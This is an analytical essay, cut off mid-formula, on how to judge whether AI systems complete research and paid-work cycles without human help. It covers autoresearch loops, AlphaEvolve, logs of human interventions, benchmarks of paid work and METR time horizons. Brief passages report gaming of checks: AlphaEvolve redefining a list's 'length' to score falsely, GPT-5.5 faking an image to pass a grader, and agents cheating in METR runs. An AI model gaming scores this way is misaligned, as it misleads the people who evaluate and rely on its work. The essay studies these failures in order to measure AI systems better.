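In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a loop of this kind called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent spent two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. It had one file it could edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. OSS Insight, a site that covers open-source software, gives the limit as five minutes. A person writes a text file that defines what the agent may change and what counts as "better", and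 tells the agent not to pause and ask whether to continue.

Only about 3 per cent of the experiments produced an improvement, so a chain in which every step had to succeed would almost always fail. The loop works because the agent detects most failures from the score within minutes and undoes those changes.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar method to a whole population of programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any new version. Language models read some of the better programs found so far and propose changes. The scoring function tests the resulting programs, and the best ones enter a database used for later proposals. In a diagram in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?".

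AlphaEvolve has produced valuable results. It found a rule for assigning work to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity across Google's data centres. It also sped up an important part of the code that trains Gemini models by 23 per cent, in days rather than the months engineers usually need. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent.

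The first argument for calling this a full cycle is that it resembles paid work. An engineer whose manager asks for faster code also gets the goal from someone else, but would still usually be said to have done the whole job. The loops also detect failures and start again hundreds of times, and other people can use the results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms from the system are running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Much of AI research may also consist of such loops. Clark argues that the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again, which requires few radical ideas.

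The objection is that people did the hardest thinking before the loop started. Novikov and colleagues framed the data-centre problem as packing items into bins and used a simulator to score each rule. Outside mathematicians suggested the problems behind most of their mathematical discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. OSS Insight concludes that autoresearch "turns research into search".

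Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. This is a good answer to the criticism, and it shows that the agent does some of the Design stage as well as Build and Run, although a person still chose the score.

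That choice matters because a loop can reject a low score but can't detect a false high one. In the three-month project, a loop that scored filters on the leaked test questions would have kept the contaminated filter and built on it. AlphaEvolve's users have seen similar failures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One user found that the system had created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". Another couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

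The system searched on its own, while people set the goals, diagnosed false successes and worked out what the results meant. However, Bäuerle and colleagues studied an interface they had designed for collaboration, so their findings don't rule out that an AI agent could have done the human tasks too.

Whether a system completes a full cycle depends on how the cycle is defined. Turning working code and a reliable score into better code is a valuable cycle, and loops like AlphaEvolve's come close to completing it, though Google's engineers still verified some of AlphaEvolve's changes before using them. A full cycle of AI research would also include choosing the problem and deciding how to measure success, which people do before these loops start.

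AI is already taking over some of that earlier work. The interface in the mathematicians' study includes an assistant that turns a plain description of a problem into a starting program and a scoring function, and another agent that looks for loopholes in them. The assistant's first drafts often needed correction, and Bäuerle and colleagues report that false successes remained common. A system would take over the work that people still do around these loops if it chose its own problem, wrote the scoring function and replaced that function when it found that it rewarded the wrong thing. If the system also delivered a checked result, it would complete the full cycle, even if it spent most of its running time in a loop like Karpathy's.

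## What counts as working without human help

A system completes a cycle autonomously if it gets no human help beyond the inputs fixed at the start. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, but it isn't clear whether guidance includes a restart after a crash or a final check for errors. People help AI systems in at least six ways, and whether a system qualifies as autonomous depends on which of these count as help.

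### Six kinds of help

The table sets out a strict criterion and a looser one, with examples from the three-month machine-learning project. The strict criterion is right for claims about a full cycle, while the looser one suits claims about a narrower cycle, such as answering a question that someone else has chosen.

| Kind of help | In the three-month project | Strict criterion | Looser criterion |
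|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Deciding to test whether a filtered tenth of the text is enough | People may name a field and a budget | People may also supply the question, before the work starts |
| Supplying hints | Suggesting a search for leaked test questions | No hints | People may clarify what they want, but not how to get it |
| Rescuing a stuck run | Repairing code, or changing the scaffold halfway | No rescues; the attempt has failed | People may restart a run after a hardware fault, without giving advice |
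| Choosing between outputs | Picking the best of ten papers | The system must choose | People may choose, if the claim counts all ten attempts and the time spent choosing |
| Checking the result | Finding an error before other teams see the paper | The system must do its own checking | People may accept or reject the finished paper, but not return it with comments |
| Owning accounts and equipment | Renting the computers | People may own everything, if they arrange access at the start | People may also give routine approvals during the run |

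A person who picks the best of several outputs can make a weak system look strong. If each attempt succeeds independently 20 per cent of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone who sees only the chosen output would greatly overestimate the system. If the system makes all ten attempts and reliably picks a good one itself, its success rate is 89 per cent, though running it costs ten times as much.

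Owning the accounts and computers a system uses is the most harmless kind of help. A laboratory will usually own them for legal reasons, whatever its AI systems can do, and a system can complete a cycle alone while people still work in the sector. Approvals are harder to classify. A manager who releases money whenever the system requests it adds nothing to the research, but one who reads the plan and refuses to fund a bad experiment improves the research, so the refusal counts as a hint.

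Encouragement is another borderline case. In August 2026, Claude found a new result while working on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Anthropic, the human input consisted mostly of messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude initially expressed doubt about making progress, and Anthropic thinks the messages helped.

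A message such as "keep going" contains no mathematics, but a person who sends it after reading the output has judged that the attempt is worth continuing. A system working alone would have to make that judgement itself, so the strict criterion should count the message as an intervention. It need not count the same message if a timer set before the run sends it, because nobody has looked at the work.

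### Keeping a record

A developer that claims its system completes cycles on its own should publish a log of the human interventions in each one. Here is an invented log for an AI system doing the three-month project.

| Hour of the run | Who started it | What the person did | Kind | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | System | Approved the rental of more computers | Approval | 5 minutes |
| 212 | Person | Restarted the run after a power failure | Rescue | 30 minutes |
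| 390 | Person | Read the results and asked whether test questions had leaked | Hint | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 610 | System | Chose one of three drafts | Choice | 4 hours |

Humans intervened four times and spent less than eight hours in total, compared with nine researcher-months for the human team. The question about leaked test questions may have saved the project, while the approval of the computers probably made no difference to its quality. A summary that gave only the totals would hide this difference and suggest that the system had almost worked alone.

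Evaluators can measure how much a hint mattered by rerunning the system several times from just before the hint, without giving it. If the system finds the leak in nine of ten reruns, the hint was a convenience, but if it succeeds in only one, the person did an essential part of the work. Reruns are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for interventions that look decisive.

The log should also include time that people spend watching. A researcher who reads every result for three months and never steps in was still there to catch mistakes. The log should include abandoned attempts too, because people learn from them how to set up the attempt that succeeds. OpenAI already measures how often people intervene in some of its agents' work, and a common format would let outsiders compare such figures between companies.

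### Ability and permission

A log records what people did, which may be more than the system needed. A bank might require a signature for every step of a job that its AI system could finish alone, while another company might let a less capable system run unattended for a month.

Most autonomy scales mix what a system can do with what people let it do. *Levels of AGI* has six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, therefore treats these levels as descriptions of how people deploy a system. A company that moves its model from "collaborator" to "agent" may have changed only its rules for using the model, not the model's ability.

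In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) separate more of the relevant properties by profiling each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. For example, an agent that works alone for days inside a sealed computer has high autonomy but low efficacy, because it cannot reach anything outside. Connecting it to the internet would raise its efficacy without making it any better at working alone.

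The Autonomous Agency Scale, which Presgraves published in July 2026, measures how far a system directs itself. It scores seven dimensions, including memory over time, tool use and goal formation, from 0 ("dormant") to 5 ("sovereign"). Each dimension gets one score for behaviour during a task that a user has started (the Active band) and another for behaviour while nobody is using the system (the Ambient band). To reach level 4 in the Ambient band, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger the system and checks whether its internal state still leads it to act.

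Presgraves scored three agents built to carry out tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Code. They averaged between 2.3 and 2.4 in the Active band and between 0.6 and 1.9 in the Ambient band. When idle, they acted only on schedules that users had configured. Only Airi, a companion program that Presgraves developed, passed the Idle-Gap Test. Presgraves was also the only rater and scored the other five systems from documentation and observed product behaviour as of May 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence about which system is most autonomous.

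The distinction between the bands is still useful, because a full cycle doesn't require Ambient autonomy. A research system can sit idle until someone gives it a brief and then complete the whole project alone. On the scale's dimension for goals, adapting sub-goals to an assigned objective is level 3, and pursuing long-term objectives without any prompt is level 4. Choosing a research question within an assigned field falls somewhere between these levels, and the strict criterion requires no more than that.

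When a system must get permission to act, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether it could work alone. If a reviewer approves 200 steps without changing any, the system may not have needed the reviewer, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Evaluators can find out by removing the approvals in a setting where mistakes are harmless, such as a sealed computer with a copy of the data, and having experts grade the result.

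### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic's Claude produced three of the best-known scientific results of 2026, with different amounts of human involvement.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who steered | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took on a problem from 1859 | Alpöge set the approach; Claude did more of the work near the end | Proof-checking software, which volunteers ran |
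| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic | Mostly the agents, with occasional instructions from Peng | Other agents, proof-checking software and an outside mathematician |
| Enzyme system resembling CRISPR | Anthropic, which launched the search | Disputed | Nobody had established its function by early October |

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note announcing the proof. In it, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

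In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) explains the step that Alpöge credits to Claude. An older method proved a related statement using polynomials with a zero repeated many times at one point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Claude's idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer highly symmetric functions from one mathematical group to another.

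Claude did not complete the work autonomously under either criterion, because Alpöge supplied mathematical direction after the work had begun. The decisive idea may have been Claude's, but a system working alone would also have had to find the situation in which that idea made sense. Running the same model with only the statement of the hypothesis and the literature available before Alpöge started would give a better estimate of how much the guidance mattered.

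Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so Claude's job was to rewrite known mathematics in a form that a computer could check. Dozens of agents finished it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

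This case comes much closer to autonomous completion. Anthropic quotes one of Peng's instructions to the agents: "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Peng was telling them which part of the proof to work on next, so the case narrowly fails even the looser criterion.

Whether people also rescued the project depends on whether Claude's first attempts count as part of it. Those attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating effectively. People then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can see what still needs proving.

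If the cycle began with the 11-day run, Prove2Me was an input, but if it began with the first attempt, people rescued the project by replacing much of the scaffold. Counting from the first attempt seems fairer, because the failed attempts supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

Anthropic later repeated the proof with less steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The scaffold sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue. These were automatic, so they don't count as interventions.

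However, the agents started with far more, including a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) that the earlier run had already proved. The list divided the theorem into 59 intermediate milestones and the final result, and that division is a substantial part of planning such a proof. The rerun is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a long plan unaided than that they can make one. Anthropic also gave each of the 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine, because over half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart when it ran out of resources.

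An enzyme discovery shows why a log is worth publishing. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

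Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Those statements address two ways the unpublished work could have influenced the result, but not how much Anthropic's staff steered the agents. A dated record of the original brief and every later message would largely settle that. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the agents found the system in an open-ended search or after people had pointed them towards a promising kind of enzyme.

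### The cost of checking

Claims about autonomous work often leave out checking, because it happens after the system has finished. Checking can cost enough to cancel the benefit of using the system. In the earlier example, a system that costs $90,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time produces a finished three-month project for an average of $180,000, compared with $225,000 for the human team. That saving disappears if checking adds $45,000 per finished project.

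A fair cost comparison between the system and a human team has to include the checking that each one needs. Suppose a researcher who costs $25,000 a month has to spend a month checking each of the system's attempts. On average, the user pays for two attempts and two checks per success, so a finished project costs $230,000, which makes the system more expensive than the human team. If the human team's project needs the same outside check, its cost rises to $250,000 and the system is cheaper again.

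Checking mathematical proofs used to take a great deal of work. Wiles presented a first version of his Fermat proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it. Two months later, a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. The final proof ran to 129 pages. Maier reports that a prose version of the Riemann proof, which Alpöge drafted with Claude and chose not to publish, ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, which is far too fast for careful checking, one person would need more than 12 years of full-time work to read it.

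Proof assistants avoid most of this reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules, so the check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it.

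Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the proof, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that further checks he ran with Claude Code on university computers found no errors.

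A person still has to check that a theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement.

An expert can usually read the statement quickly, but a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The statement may also cover less than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

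Running the check can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib. But the check mostly takes computer time, and AI systems can now write much of the Lean code too. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

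Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, interesting or understandable. For the August result, Claude's agents downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Claude still recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end.

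Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, and its second draft is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 unproved assumptions and takes some inputs from the Lean proof. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they will need explanations like this to use its methods elsewhere.

Most other fields have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can run software against a set of tests, but the tests cover only the failures someone thought of. In the three-month project, a second team that reran the code would reproduce the filter's contamination and could get the same gain. To catch the error, someone would have to suspect a leak and look for it.

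Checking the enzyme finding is harder still. Agents can compare a DNA sequence with every public database, but that would not reveal unpublished work in Copenhagen. Finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory experiments, which take time even if an AI system designs them. The 950 agents needed 21 hours for their search, and weeks later nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

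## Which work matters strategically

A system can complete a full cycle of work alone and still produce something that hardly anyone needs. "High-value" may refer to the market price of the finished result. It may instead refer to the work's effect on an outcome, such as deaths from a disease, compared with what would have happened without the work. Or it may refer to strategic leverage, the work's power to speed up further AI progress or shift the balance between states or firms. The table gives rough judgements for four pieces of work.

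| Work | Market price | Effect on an outcome | Strategic leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company | Hundreds of dollars | Small | None |
| Showing that a cheap, unpatented drug prevents strokes | Low, because no company can profit much from it | Very large | Small |
| The three-month machine-learning project | About $225,000 in researchers' pay | Small at first | Moderate, because it makes training cheaper |
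| Finding a flaw in widely used encryption | No public price | Depends on who learns of it first | Very large |

Price is the easiest of these to measure, but it falls when AI can do the work cheaply. If AI systems could make adverts for a dollar each, a threshold such as "earns $1 million a year from adverts" would become harder to reach as the systems improved. A threshold based on price should therefore use what people charged before AI could do the work.

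Measuring an AI system's effect on an outcome requires estimating what people would have achieved without it. Suppose a drug prevents 1,000 strokes a year, and an AI system discovers this two years before human researchers would have. The system's work prevents 2,000 strokes, because after those two years people would have had the drug's benefits anyway.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

In October 2025, two teams published benchmarks of paid work with very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the benchmark's 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. The team valued each task by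 multiplying those hours by the occupation's median wage, so its value is the cost of labour, which may differ from what a client would pay.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better or equally good 47.6 per cent of the time.

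That model is now several generations old. In a newer result, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news roundup from DeepLearning.AI. The score is an Elo rating, a measure from chess that ranks competitors through paired comparisons. Opus 5 finished more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but the rating doesn't measure how often either model matches an expert.

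The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, gathered mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

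Three evaluators compared each AI attempt with the freelancer's work. An attempt succeeded if most of them thought that it met the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of projects. Scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | Highest-scoring system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
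| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The autumn score comes from Scale Labs' leaderboard, which lists GPT-6 Astra just behind at 20.83 per cent. Anthropic published the November score when it released the model, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports it.

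Better scaffolds account for some of the increase. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. These additions count as part of the system, so the higher scores are fair, but we can't tell from the scores how much the models alone improved.

The July tests also show why cost matters. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, a user who tried it on every project could spend about $950 per accepted result, well above the average price of $633. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the figure would be about $360. Neither figure includes the time needed to check which results are acceptable.

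### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference partly to instructions, which were detailed in GDPval's tasks but left much unspecified in the freelance briefs. Patwardhan and colleagues did find that models performed worse with less context. But Mazeika and colleagues obtained each freelance brief and its files from the person who had done the work, so that the material would contain enough information to complete the project.

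The evidence is against another possible explanation, that the freelance projects are longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index were not lower on projects that took people more hours.

The type of work probably explains more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work like writing, web search and administration, while many of their own projects call for 3D models, animation or floor plans. Agents often failed because they couldn't check visual or audio work. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the AI's deliverables and missing or incomplete parts in 36 per cent. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for charts. Both benchmarks could therefore be accurate, with the models of late 2025 matching professionals on about half of a set of well-specified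 office tasks and on almost none of a set of freelance projects.

The choice of grader can also change a score a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges can't yet use 3D software reliably.

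Both benchmarks start from a written brief, so neither tests a full cycle in which the system also chooses the problem. Both also exclude work that requires conversation with other people. Fable 5.2's score means it can often get from a brief to an acceptable product alone, but not that it could do 41 per cent of freelancers' jobs.

Epoch AI has tested models against a standard closer to an employer's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. A bad report can earn rubric points for its good parts and still save its reader no time.

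### Why price is a poor guide to ability

A system's success rate doesn't show what its successes are worth. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the projects that Manus completed accounted for 1.2 per cent of the total price of all the projects in the index. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the same share of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 in total and Grok's $858. Each completed only about five, so this difference could be due to chance.

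Much larger differences are possible because a few projects cost so much. A system that completed every project up to the median price of $200, and none above it, would complete half of them. It would earn at most 16 per cent of the total money, because its earnings would average at most $100 across all projects, while the average price is $633.

In OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs, a job's price did not correlate with how often models completed it. The reason is unclear. Harder jobs tend to take people longer, which should raise their price, but clients' budgets and deadlines also affect prices, and models may struggle with different things than people do. A milestone such as "earns $1 million from freelance software work" therefore measures income and is weak evidence of how hard a job the system can do.

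### Whether AI research sets the pace for other work

AI research is the leading candidate for work with high strategic leverage. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that two domains are likely to set the pace for all the others. One is AI research, and the other is AI production, which includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that supply the electricity. Her argument has four steps:

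1. When AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do, AI will in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.
2. They will speed up progress and create systems that can learn new skills from far less data.
3. Those systems will learn to operate robots, mine raw materials, make chips and do the other work involved in AI production.
4. Systems that can do such varied physical work better than people will also be able to outperform them at almost any other physical task with a measurable result.

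The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. A million AI researchers might make existing models cheaper and better at coding without finding a way to learn from much less data. In that case, each new sector would still need its own training data, and automating AI research would do less for the rest of the economy.

Toner and colleagues give planners a reason to watch AI research even if they doubt Cotra's forecast. Progress could accelerate in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside them. It could also widen the gap between the leading companies and everyone else. Participants in the 2025 workshop broadly agreed that this was possible and worth preparing for, but those with strong views disagreed about whether to expect rapid progress or an early plateau. New data may not settle the dispute, because the two groups make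 different assumptions about how AI research works.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) is sceptical about rapid acceleration. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that new ideas become harder to find, that impressive gains in AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources.

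A simplified model, not Naam's own, shows what this estimate could mean. Suppose people alone would make *H* units of progress a year, and each unit of progress allows AI to add a further fraction *r* of a unit. Total progress is then *H*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals *H*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 1 the sum has no limit, and progress sustains itself. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI increases the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent.

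Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had reached about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused the whole increase, *r* would be 0.5 in the simplified model, with a range of 0.23 to 0.67. These values are all higher than Naam's estimate implies, but still below 1. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

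AI research can determine how quickly other sectors advance even if Naam is right that the loop won't sustain itself. If AI progress only doubled in speed and the gains carried over to other work, advances that would have taken ten years would take five, and planners in other sectors would have half as long to prepare.

### Limits from computing and physical work

Researchers who think faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose one month of the three-month machine-learning project is spent waiting for models to train. If AI did everything else 100 times faster, the project would still take slightly more than a month, a speed-up of about 2.9 times. A million AI researchers could run more projects at once only if there were enough chips for both the experiments and the AI researchers themselves.

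AI systems can relax this limit somewhat by choosing better experiments or using computers more efficiently. AlphaEvolve, for example, recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, but that is tiny compared with the growth in the number of researchers that Cotra describes. To remove the limit, AI systems would need to find much larger savings or help produce many more chips.

Producing more chips and power requires physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Robots compete with people on cost in only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

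Under Cotra's argument, faster AI research would break this trend, so the 40-year figure does not refute the argument, though it does show how much would have to change. Prices also matter less to a government or company that wants chips urgently and will pay more for robots than for workers. Even so, a factory takes time to build, while a company can copy a new AI model onto its existing computers almost at once. AI research could therefore be automated well before AI production, so planners should track them with separate thresholds.

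### Cryptography

Work can also shift the balance of power between states without speeding up AI progress. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is the clearest recent example. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer confirm, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist attacks by future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

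Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which cryptographers usually measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root, for example from a trillion steps to a million. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

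Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's data. Its main benefit was stopping a weak method from becoming a standard. If a hostile government had found the weakness first and kept it secret, it might have been able to forge signatures years later, once other countries relied on HAWK. Who benefited from the discovery therefore depended on who made it and whether they published it.

The risk is more immediate when the cryptography is already in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist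 quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

These discoveries did not require AI to be good at most kinds of work. In the month Anthropic published the HAWK attack, the best model tested on the Remote Labor Index still failed about five in six freelance projects. A planner who waited until AI could do most remote work would have missed the warning from cryptography.

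A researcher worked with Claude on HAWK, so the case shows that large strategic effects may come before full autonomy. It isn't evidence that an AI system can complete such a cycle alone. A government that protects secrets should therefore also set a threshold for what a small team can achieve with AI, because an attacker has no reason to refuse human help.

### Choosing which domains need a threshold

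Planners can't monitor every kind of work closely. A domain deserves a threshold of its own if all four of these statements are true:

- Someone in particular would have to act differently if an AI system could complete the cycle at an affordable cost.
- The effects would be large outside the domain, whether on AI progress, the balance between states or firms, or an outcome such as public health.
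- The effects could arrive before people had finished preparing for them.
- No threshold already in use would give an earlier warning.

AI research meets all four conditions because a company could use a faster research system before outsiders knew it existed. This holds even if Naam is right that a runaway is unlikely. Cryptography also meets them because replacing encryption takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before the public did, don't plan to finish replacing theirs until 2027.

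Freelance animation doesn't qualify as strategic work because AI that could do it well would have little effect on AI progress or national power, though it would matter a great deal to animators and the platforms where they find work. The Remote Labor Index already tracks animation along with other kinds of work.

AI production is the hardest of these to classify. Its effects would be enormous, but outsiders can see factories and power plants being built, and robot prices would probably have to fall a long way before it happened. For now, planners can track construction and robot prices instead of setting a separate threshold for automated production. They would need one if AI research began to make robots cheaper much faster than in the past.

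## Task length and reliability

A system that usually completes hour-long tasks may rarely complete week-long ones. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because they found the real-world meaning of benchmark scores unclear. Their measurements are now out of date, but METR still uses the method, and its chart of time horizons by date is one of the best known in AI.

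### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts by timing people. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR sets the task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. If two people succeed in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long instead of 5. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

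METR then runs the AI agents on the same tasks. Staff choose a scaffold using a small practice set, and the agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger test set. Software scores the attempts. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated, and change those scores.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *s* is the slope of the curve, then:

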